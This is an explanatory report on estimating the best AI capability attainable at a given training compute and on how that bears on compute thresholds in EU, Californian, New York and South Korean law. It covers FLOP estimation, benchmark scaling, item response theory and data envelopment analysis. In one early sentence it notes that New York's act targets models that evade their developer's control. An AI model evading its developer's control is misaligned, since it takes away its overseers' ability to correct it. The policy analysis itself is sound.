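# Estimating the Best AI Capability Attainable at a Given Training Compute, and Its Use in Regulatory Thresholds

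## Compute thresholds and the idea of a capability frontier

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the law places a duty on an AI developer or presumes something about its model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have such thresholds in law. Their legislators were concerned with what models can do. New York's act, for instance, lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Training compute doesn't measure these capabilities directly, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

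A compute threshold works only as well as compute indicates capability. If a developer can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the law doesn't cover it. If most models above the threshold are harmless, the law burdens their developers for little benefit. To judge either risk, a regulator needs to know the highest capability that developers can get from a given amount of compute at a given date. Economists have estimated similar maximums since the 1950s, first for farms and later for hospitals and electricity networks, and they call the resulting curve a frontier.

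### Counting operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A law review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured separately, in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need some 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom operate at full speed.

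Numbers of this size are easier to handle as logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of 10^25 is 25, and each increase of one in the logarithm means ten times as much compute. Doubling the compute adds about 0.3. Researchers plot compute this way partly because models range over many powers of ten, and partly because multiplying compute by a given factor tends to raise capability scores by a similar amount. For example, going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations may add about as many points as going from 10^23 to 10^24, although it takes ten times as many extra operations.

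### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company behind a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute.

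The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a form of legislation it adopts itself under powers given to it by the Parliament and the member states. The threshold has not changed so far. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the consolidated text as of that date, marks no change to the article. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

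Penalties have backed the threshold since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

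A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose", and so whether the Act's lighter duties on documentation and copyright apply. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind companies but explain how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave it as the current figure at the end of July 2026. To meet the criterion, a model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission treats this criterion as indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not considered general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be.

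The Commission's figure of 10^23 is typical of models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on a large amount of data. The draft for public consultation had contained a different value, because several of the reference models had used less compute. The Commission then changed the number after excluding those models, which it considered non-commercial research projects that did not represent what the Act should cover. The threshold therefore depended on which models the Commission treated as comparable, and anyone who estimates a capability frontier must also decide which models to compare.

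The first threshold in the United States came from a federal order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on returning to office, but two state laws use the same number. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general models that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (Here "frontier" is a legal label for a large training run, unrelated to the economists' curve.) New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version closely tracks the Californian law. It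 will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

Both states also base some requirements on a developer's size. The New York State Senate's text requires every developer above the 10^26 threshold to publish a basic transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its rules also cover developers who have begun training and intend to pass the threshold,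 so duties can begin before a model is finished.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks over each system's lifetime and to set up a way to handle safety incidents. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, and adds tests of how advanced the technology is and how serious its potential effects are. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

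These laws differ in whether they can cover a capable model that falls below the compute threshold. In California and New York, a model below 10^26 operations is outside the frontier-model rules however capable it is. South Korea's extra tests only narrow the group of models above its threshold, so they don't bring in a capable model below it. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model, though it must first find out that the model exists and build a case. A poor estimate of the link between compute and capability therefore does more damage in the two American states than in the EU, at least when the error leaves a capable model below the threshold.

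### Why legislators settled on compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for compute as a regulatory measure. Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing power, can verify it without learning trade secrets. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model. But Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter and to base the required precautions on evaluations of the model itself. The Commission's guidelines likewise describe compute as "an imperfect proxy".

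The evidence for using compute as a proxy is strongest for loss, a measure of the error in a model's predictions. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early models could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a regulator who knows only a model's compute can infer only a range of possible capabilities, and the width of that range has to be determined empirically.

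A threshold meant to leave no dangerous model beneath it depends on the best capability attainable at a given training compute, not the average. Suppose that models trained with 10^25 FLOP typically score 45 on some test, and the best of them score 60. Using the average, a regulator worried about a score of 55 would wrongly conclude that 10^25 FLOP is safe, even though the best models exceed 55.

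### Farrell's frontier

*The Measurement of Productive Efficiency*, a 1957 paper by the economist Michael Farrell, gave the study of such upper edges its modern form. Farrell wanted to know how much more a firm or an industry could produce without using more resources. His method starts from records of each producer's inputs and output. The producers that get the most output from given inputs, or use the least input for a given output, form the best-practice frontier. Every other producer's efficiency is measured against that frontier as a ratio. For example, a farm that harvests 70 tonnes where the best comparable farm harvests 100 has an efficiency of 0.7. Farrell tried the method on agriculture in what were then the 48 US states.

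For AI models, training compute is the input and a capability score, which summarises performance on one or more benchmarks, is the output. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so two developers can use the same compute on very different combinations of the two. A developer who trains a huge model on too little data will get a poor score for the compute used. Farrell worked with several inputs, so he could look at the mix separately. When compute is the only input, a bad mix is counted as part of the model's shortfall from the frontier, along with inferior data or outdated methods.

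The shortfall may also not reflect a real fault. Benchmarks have a limited number of questions, training runs vary, and compute estimates can be far off. Economists divide a producer's distance from the frontier into inefficiency, which is a true failure to reach best practice, and noise, which is chance and measurement error. The methods that grew out of Farrell's paper differ mainly in how they make that division.

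### Two readings of one gap

The example below illustrates the geometry with six invented models and invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | log10 of compute | Score | Logit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^23 | 23 | 20 | −1.39 |
| B | 10^24 | 24 | 40 | −0.41 |
| C | 10^24 | 24 | 28 | −0.94 |
| D | 10^25 | 25 | 52 | 0.08 |
| E | 10^25 | 25 | 45 | −0.20 |
| F | 10^26 | 26 | 60 | 0.41 |

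At each level of compute the best models are A, B, D and F. Joining them with straight lines on the logarithmic scale gives a rough frontier, and C and E lie below it.

With the same compute, B scored 40 and C scored 28, so C is 12 points short and its efficiency in Farrell's sense is 28/40, or 0.7. This vertical reading compares scores at the same compute. The horizontal reading holds the score fixed and finds the least compute that would produce it. On the line from A to B, a score of 28 corresponds to a base-10 logarithm of compute of 23.4, or about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. C used 10^24 FLOP, about four times as much. That multiple is a compute factor, and AI researchers often express improvements the same way. Heim and Koessler, for instance, cite estimates that the training and other enhancements applied after a model's main training run can improve it as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase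 in compute would.

The two readings can give different impressions, as E looks much better than C by score but nearly equal to it by compute. E is 7 points below D, while C's gap is 12 points. But the frontier is flatter between B and D, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points instead of 20. A score of 45 falls on that line at a log compute of about 24.4, or 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so E used 3.8 times the compute it needed.

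The horizontal figures also depend more heavily on assumptions. B and C have the same compute, so the difference in their scores comes directly from the table. But nobody trained a model at 10^23.4 FLOP, and the estimate that one would score 28 depends entirely on the line between A and B. If we drew a straight line between the same two models against compute instead of its logarithm, it would reach a score of 28 at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and C's compute factor would drop from four to about 2.2.

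A regulator can use both readings. If a threshold is already in force, the vertical reading shows how capable a model can be without exceeding it. A threshold of "greater than 10^25 FLOP" would not cover D, which scores 52 and was trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP. To choose a threshold, the regulator would start with a worrying score and read across. If that score is 45, the frontier reaches it at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a threshold based on E would be almost four times too high.

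The last column of the table deals with a difficulty in the scores. A percentage cannot go above 100, but a straight line fitted to percentages eventually will. Points near the ceiling are also harder to compare with points in the middle: going from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 59% removes fewer than a fifth. The logit transformation stretches the scale at both ends. For a score y written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it is

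logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)),

the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no logit, so analysts have to adjust or drop them. For the six invented models, which stay between 20 and 60, the transformation changes little. It matters a good deal on a benchmark that the leading models have nearly solved.

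### What "attainable" can mean

Calling the frontier the highest attainable score leaves room for three different claims, and arguments about thresholds often slide from one to another.

The most modest definition of the frontier is the best score *observed so far*. At 10^24 FLOP in the example, it is 40, which is model B's score. It describes a particular set of models on a particular date. Adding another model can raise the figure but cannot lower it. The figure also depends on any luck in B's result and on which developers have disclosed their compute.

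"Attainable" can also mean the score that a competent developer using current methods could *reliably reach*. This may be lower than the best observed score. If B's developer had a lucky run, or B's training data included some of the test questions, a second attempt might give 35. It may also be higher, because the companies with the best methods tend to focus on much larger models, and nobody may have made a serious attempt at 10^24 for some time. To estimate this version of the frontier, an analyst needs a fair number of models and an assumption about noise.

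The most ambitious claim is about the highest score possible in principle with 10^24 operations, using any method, including methods nobody has thought of. B's result, if genuine, shows that this score is at least 40. It gives no upper limit, and results from more models would not either. Farrell faced the same choice in 1957 between a theoretical frontier that engineers might specify and an empirical one based on the best results in practice. Farrell preferred the empirical one because a complicated process is hard to specify in theory and the specification is likely to be too optimistic. There is even less basis for specifying a theoretical frontier in AI. Scaling laws do not provide that basis, because researchers fit them to models trained with existing methods.

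The EU's legislation draws on the first two senses. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This is a standard of best observed performance, and it rises as the leading models improve. The Commission's duty to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art is closer to a standard of what developers can reliably reach. Whether a fixed threshold stays appropriate for years also depends on methods that do not exist yet, and data on existing models provide no information about those methods. The laws address this through review. The Commission can amend its figure, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, and the New York office in charge of the RAISE Act will include any recommended changes in an annual report from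 2028.

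## Measuring compute and capability

The six models in the example above are invented, so their compute and scores are exact. For real models, both figures are usually estimates. Most developers of leading models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it. A capability score depends on which tests a model took and how the tester ran them. Every method of estimating a frontier starts from these two numbers, and an error in either can be mistaken for a difference in efficiency.

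### Counting from the model or from the chips

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a prediction, it performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. During training it then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

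where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B, which has about 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13), or about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models, estimates the model's training compute at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

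Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out operations that grow with the length of the text, but these are usually minor. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% below its detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

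The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta reported about 1.72 million A100 chip-hours for Llama 2 70B, which Epoch AI converts to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The parameter formula, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is often the most uncertain input, because developers seldom report it and it typically ranges from 30% to 50% in large runs.

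Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Even a difference this small can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. For example, estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

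Estimates from the parameter formula and from chip-hours can also differ because the methods count different operations. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 operations searching for each move and only about 10^11 learning from it. The parameter formula, applied to the learning step, would miss the search, which took about 540 times as many operations. Chip-hours include both. Some language models are now trained in a similar way, by writing many attempted answers and then learning from them.

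### When developers disclose little

Epoch AI labels its records by how uncertain they are. It gives a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a 90% range of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the American thresholds.

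Estimates of the same model's training compute can differ widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. That is about 62 times the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models.

| Basis of the estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) |
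|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, apparently inferred from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's hardware assumptions, multiplied out at 30–50% utilisation | 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 |

The middle row comes from Epoch AI's work on OpenAI's spending, which assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Even the high end of the resulting compute range is less than a fifth of the MIT figure. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, an eighth of the MIT figure. The MIT figure is probably much too high, and the 6.4 × 10^25 figure is probably somewhat too low.

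For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token counts from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which are estimates. They acknowledged the uncertainty and repeated their analysis without the 16 models concerned. Their main conclusion, that scale drives the best scores, still held. Sixteen bad figures can distort a frontier more easily than a result about the average of 809 models, because a frontier may depend on one or two models at each level of compute.

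Inferring compute from benchmark scores is imprecise. Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to compute on models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate the compute of models that don't disclose it. When Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the true figure, which put the model above the EU threshold when its actual compute was below it.

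Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores are useless for estimating a frontier, however accurate they are on average. Suppose a developer finds a way to get an unusually high score from 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The method would infer from that score that the model used more compute, perhaps 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it back on the ordinary curve. The data would then not show that the model is unusually efficient, though such models are the ones a regulator most needs to find. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

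### Which compute belongs to a model

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide what to count as training compute. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text and becomes a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model, for example to follow instructions. Until recently, post-training used very little compute compared with pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that training on example answers, one of the main stages of post-training, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B.

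Reasoning training rewards a model for solving problems and teaches it to work through long chains of steps before answering. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Even a 10% increase would move the model only 0.04 orders of magnitude along a logarithmic compute axis, so a chart of score against compute would show an almost vertical jump.

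DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that such methods reduce the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, though the figure varies by benchmark and rests on limited data. On a frontier that mixes models from before and after this change, the older ones will appear inefficient.

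In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Imagine a student with 10 billion parameters and a teacher with 200 billion. Both read 10 trillion tokens while the student trains, and the teacher had earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens of its own. The student's compute then depends on the accounting rule:

| What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^23 |
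| Also the teacher's outputs during the student's training | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's original training | 2.3 × 10^25 |

Depending on what is counted, the same student model is either far below the EU threshold or at more than twice the threshold. Epoch AI and its co-authors report that current policies typically count only the student's training run. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, but not the teacher's original training, because they think a model's total should include only computation tied to that model's own training. They acknowledge that synthetic data, or text that another model generates for training, is a difficult case. Their principle would exclude the compute used to generate it because developers can reuse the data for many models, but a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities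 that count. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget.

Computation at the time of use raises scores without further training. A reasoning model allowed to write more steps before answering usually does better, and so does one with a code interpreter or web search. Training compute doesn't include any of this. One response is to leave out reasoning models, as Mertens and colleagues did with ten of them, but a frontier estimated that way describes an older kind of model. Another is to record the budget at the time of use alongside each score and compare models only at similar budgets. A regulator concerned with the highest attainable capability would presumably want the score at a generous budget, since a malicious user can pay for one.

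### Putting different tests on one scale

A score on a single benchmark is the simplest measure of capability, but it only distinguishes models within a limited range. Weak models all score close to what guessing would give, and strong ones all approach the maximum. Guessing yields 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so analysts often rescale the result so that a raw 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. Mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A frontier estimated on a nearly solved benchmark flattens because few questions are still hard for the best models, and readers may wrongly conclude that more compute has stopped helping.

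Combining benchmarks extends the range of capability that analysts can measure. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models, then a second that captures the most remaining variation. An analysis of Epoch AI's data found that two components accounted for most of the variation. The first resembled general ability, and the second separated out models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. The basic method requires a score for every model on every benchmark, but few models have a complete set, so analysts must fill the gaps by assumption or drop incomplete records.

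Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, handles the gaps better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models, and their method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

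C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the inverse of the logit, so it turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Three invented models show how this links tests. X took only test 1 and scored 73%. Y took only test 2 and scored 50%. Z took both, scoring 50% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. In this example, α is 1 for both tests. Z's 50% means its capability equals the difficulty of test 1, and its 27% means its capability is one unit below the difficulty of test 2, so test 2 is one unit harder than test 1. X's 73% puts it one unit above test 1. Y's 50% puts it level with test 2, which is also one unit above test 1. X and Y are therefore equally capable, although their scores differ by 23 points and they have no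 test in common.

With real data, the links run through many models at once. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks to 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, choosing the values that best matched all the scores together. They excluded models tested on three or fewer benchmarks because so few scores would not constrain those models' values well. The fit did not use release dates or compute, so the index avoids the circularity of compute inferred from scores. The current version uses 41 benchmarks and adds Bayesian modelling, which gives each index score an uncertainty range.

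The scale has no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Their ratio is 0.60, but moving the zero down by one unit would make it 0.71. Farrell's efficiency ratio, which is meaningful for tonnes of wheat, is therefore meaningless on this index. Differences between capabilities are still meaningful, and so are compute factors, because they compare amounts of compute.

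A single index score can also fail to show the capabilities a regulator cares about. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the index predicted, and worse on one that requires interpreting images. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model developed for biology could have an average score and still be among the most dangerous in that field.

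### Errors in the scores

A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. Mertens and colleagues took most of their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave every model five worked examples before each question. To cover proprietary models, they added scores from another leaderboard, some of which developers had reported. Their mathematics data combined results from tests with four worked examples and tests with none. A poor prompt or a missing tool lowers a model's score, which makes the model look less efficient than it is.

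Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, works in the other direction. If a model would normally get half the questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it scores 60%, a gain of about 0.41 in logits. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute goes with a gain of about 0.79, so this amount of memorisation would look like a 3.3-fold improvement in compute efficiency. Contamination distorts a frontier more than an average because inflated scores tend to be among the highest at their level of compute, and the highest scores define the frontier.

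### What errors in compute do to a slope

Errors in scores move points up or down and tend to cancel out over many models, but errors in compute move points sideways and distort the fitted line in a way that more data doesn't fix. Suppose four more invented models all lie exactly on a line where ten times as much compute adds 12 points to the score, but the recorded compute for each is too high or too low by a factor of about three.

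| Model | True log10 of compute | Recorded log10 of compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 23 | 23.5 | 20 |
| Q | 24 | 23.5 | 32 |
| R | 25 | 24.5 | 44 |
| S | 26 | 26.5 | 56 |

An ordinary regression on the recorded figures gives a slope of 10 instead of 12. If the errors were factors of ten in the same directions, the slope would be 6.7. When errors are unrelated to true compute, the expected result in a large sample is

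fitted slope = true slope × V/(V + E),

where V is the variance of the true log compute and E the variance of the errors. Random errors spread the points out sideways without raising or lowering them, so the line through them is flatter.

In the MIT data, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If log compute follows a bell curve with that spread, compute errors of the size Epoch AI expects in its "confident" records would flatten the slope by roughly 9%. Errors typical of "likely" records would flatten it by roughly 29%, and those typical of "speculative" records by nearly half.

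A flatter line leads to a higher threshold. If a score of 56 is dangerous, the true line puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The line fitted to the recorded figures puts it at 10^26.3, twice as high. With tenfold errors, the threshold would be about 16 times too high.

The errors also make efficient models look inefficient. P and Q have the same recorded compute, so P looks 12 points short of best practice, although both are exactly on the line. Q appears to have reached 32 with less than a third of the compute it used. A method that draws its frontier through the best recorded results will pick out models like Q, whose compute is understated. Allowing for noise in the scores doesn't solve this, because the errors are in the compute figures.

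Real errors are unlikely to be as random as these. Developers of the largest models disclose the least, so the largest errors are probably at the top of the compute range, where a single model can change the slope of the fitted line. For GPT-4.5, the MIT estimate of training compute is 1.8 orders of magnitude higher than Epoch AI's. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 among the smaller half of major developers' models and 0.47 among the larger half. Overestimated compute for the largest models may explain some of that difference, though returns to compute could also actually be lower at that scale.

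### Few usable data near the thresholds

Epoch AI's database now contains 3,731 models, according to its documentation, and 1,429 of them (38%) have a training compute figure. About 521 models were, or may have been, trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Fewer can be used to estimate a capability frontier, because the database goes back to 1950, covers game-playing and image systems, and includes compute figures inferred from benchmarks. Usable models also need comparable test scores.

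Large samples can be less informative than they look. The MIT study covers 809 models, but 770 entries from the Hugging Face leaderboard derive from only 211 base models. When an adapted version had no token count of its own, Mertens and colleagues used its base model's. Dozens of versions can therefore be assigned the same compute, and comparing them shows a lot about how much post-training varies but little about the effect of more compute.

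The leaderboard also has the least data at the compute levels where regulators most need it. It lacked several of the largest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), had no scores for proprietary models, and closed in March 2025. Qwen-2.5 72B, one of the larger open models of its time, falls just short of 10^25 FLOP. Most models above that level are proprietary. Epoch AI has much less compute data for these, and their developers release few models below 10^25 FLOP that could be compared with open ones. An analyst studying models around the EU threshold therefore has to combine open models with proprietary ones that lack good compute figures.

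Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, names 33 models. Nine have estimates that Epoch AI calls high-precision, and eight have no estimate. Several of the others have estimates inferred from benchmark scores, which an analyst should leave out. Another 22 models might belong on the list, but too little is known to decide. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Analysts can use those models to estimate the frontier there only if developers disclose enough to place them on it.

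## Data envelopment analysis: an envelope around the best models

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) draws the frontier as the tightest envelope around the best recorded cases. It needs no formula relating compute to scores and can be run on half a dozen models, which makes it attractive when data near the legal thresholds are so thin. But it treats every recorded figure as exact. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes published the method in 1978 to compute Farrell's efficiency ratios. Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano (2025), in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*, cite a count of more than 10,000 articles on it, in fields including education, farming, banking and health.

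### The linear programme

DEA solves a small optimisation problem for each model in turn. Call the model under assessment o, write x for compute and y for score, and give each model j in the data a weight λ_j. The output-oriented version, which holds compute fixed and looks for a higher score, is:

maximise η, subject to

- Σ λ_j x_j ≤ x_o
- Σ λ_j y_j ≥ η y_o
- Σ λ_j = 1
- λ_j ≥ 0 for every j

The weights define a hypothetical model, a mixture of the recorded ones. The first constraint limits the mixture to no more compute than model o uses. The second requires it to score at least η times as much as o. The third makes the weights add up to 1, so that the mixture is an average of recorded models and not a scaled-up copy of one. The last rules out negative weights. The largest possible η is the factor by which o's score could rise with no extra compute, and o's efficiency is 1/η.

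Model C in the six-model example scored 28 with 10^24 FLOP, a base-10 log compute of 24. A mixture of half A and half D has the same average log compute and an average score of 36, which gives η = 36/28, or 1.29. Putting all the weight on B gives 40/28, or 1.43. No other mixture gives a higher η, so C's efficiency is 28/40, or 0.70. The efficiency of E is 45/52, or 0.87, and that of A, B, D and F is 1.

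The input-oriented version holds the score fixed and minimises compute. For C, the best mixture is 60% A and 40% B, with a log compute of 23.4. C's is 24, so the mixture saves a factor of 10^0.6, or about four. DEA software would report the ratio 23.4/24, or 0.975, which looks like a saving of 2.5%. The ratio also depends on the unit. If the analyst counted in petaFLOP (10^15 operations), the logarithms would be 8.4 and 9, and the ratio 0.93. Anyone who runs DEA on log compute should therefore ignore the reported input ratio and convert the difference in logarithms back into a compute factor.

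Ratios of scores have the same problem on scales without a natural zero, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or logits. On these scales, the analyst can maximise a difference β instead of a ratio η, replacing η y_o with y_o + β. Bolós and colleagues call this type of model directional. The frontier stays the same, and C falls short of it by 12 points, or by about half a logit.

### Constant returns, variable returns and the staircase

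Constraining the weights to add up to 1 gives what economists call variable returns to scale. The 1978 version had no such constraint and so assumed constant returns, meaning that ten times the input yields ten times the output. This assumption suits test scores poorly. A scored 20 with 10^23 FLOP, so under constant returns the frontier reaches 200 at 10^24 FLOP, on a test with a maximum of 100. Taking the logarithm of compute doesn't solve the problem, because efficiency then depends on the unit of compute. F then has the best ratio of score to log compute, and B's efficiency is 0.72 if we count in FLOP but 0.81 if we count in petaFLOP.

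Analysts can also require the weights to add up to at most 1, which extends the frontier down to zero compute and a score of zero. For training compute, though, the alternative to variable returns most worth considering is the free disposal hull, which allows only weights of 0 or 1, so each model's competitor is a single real model. The frontier becomes a staircase, with a score of 40 from 10^24 FLOP until just below 10^25, 52 from 10^25 until just below 10^26, and 60 from 10^26 onward.

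| Frontier | C's efficiency by score | C's compute factor | Compute needed for a score of 50 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable returns, log compute | 0.70 | 4.0 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Variable returns, raw compute | 0.70 | 2.2 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Free disposal hull | 0.70 | 1.0 | 10^25 |
| Constant returns, raw compute | 0.14 | 7.1 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

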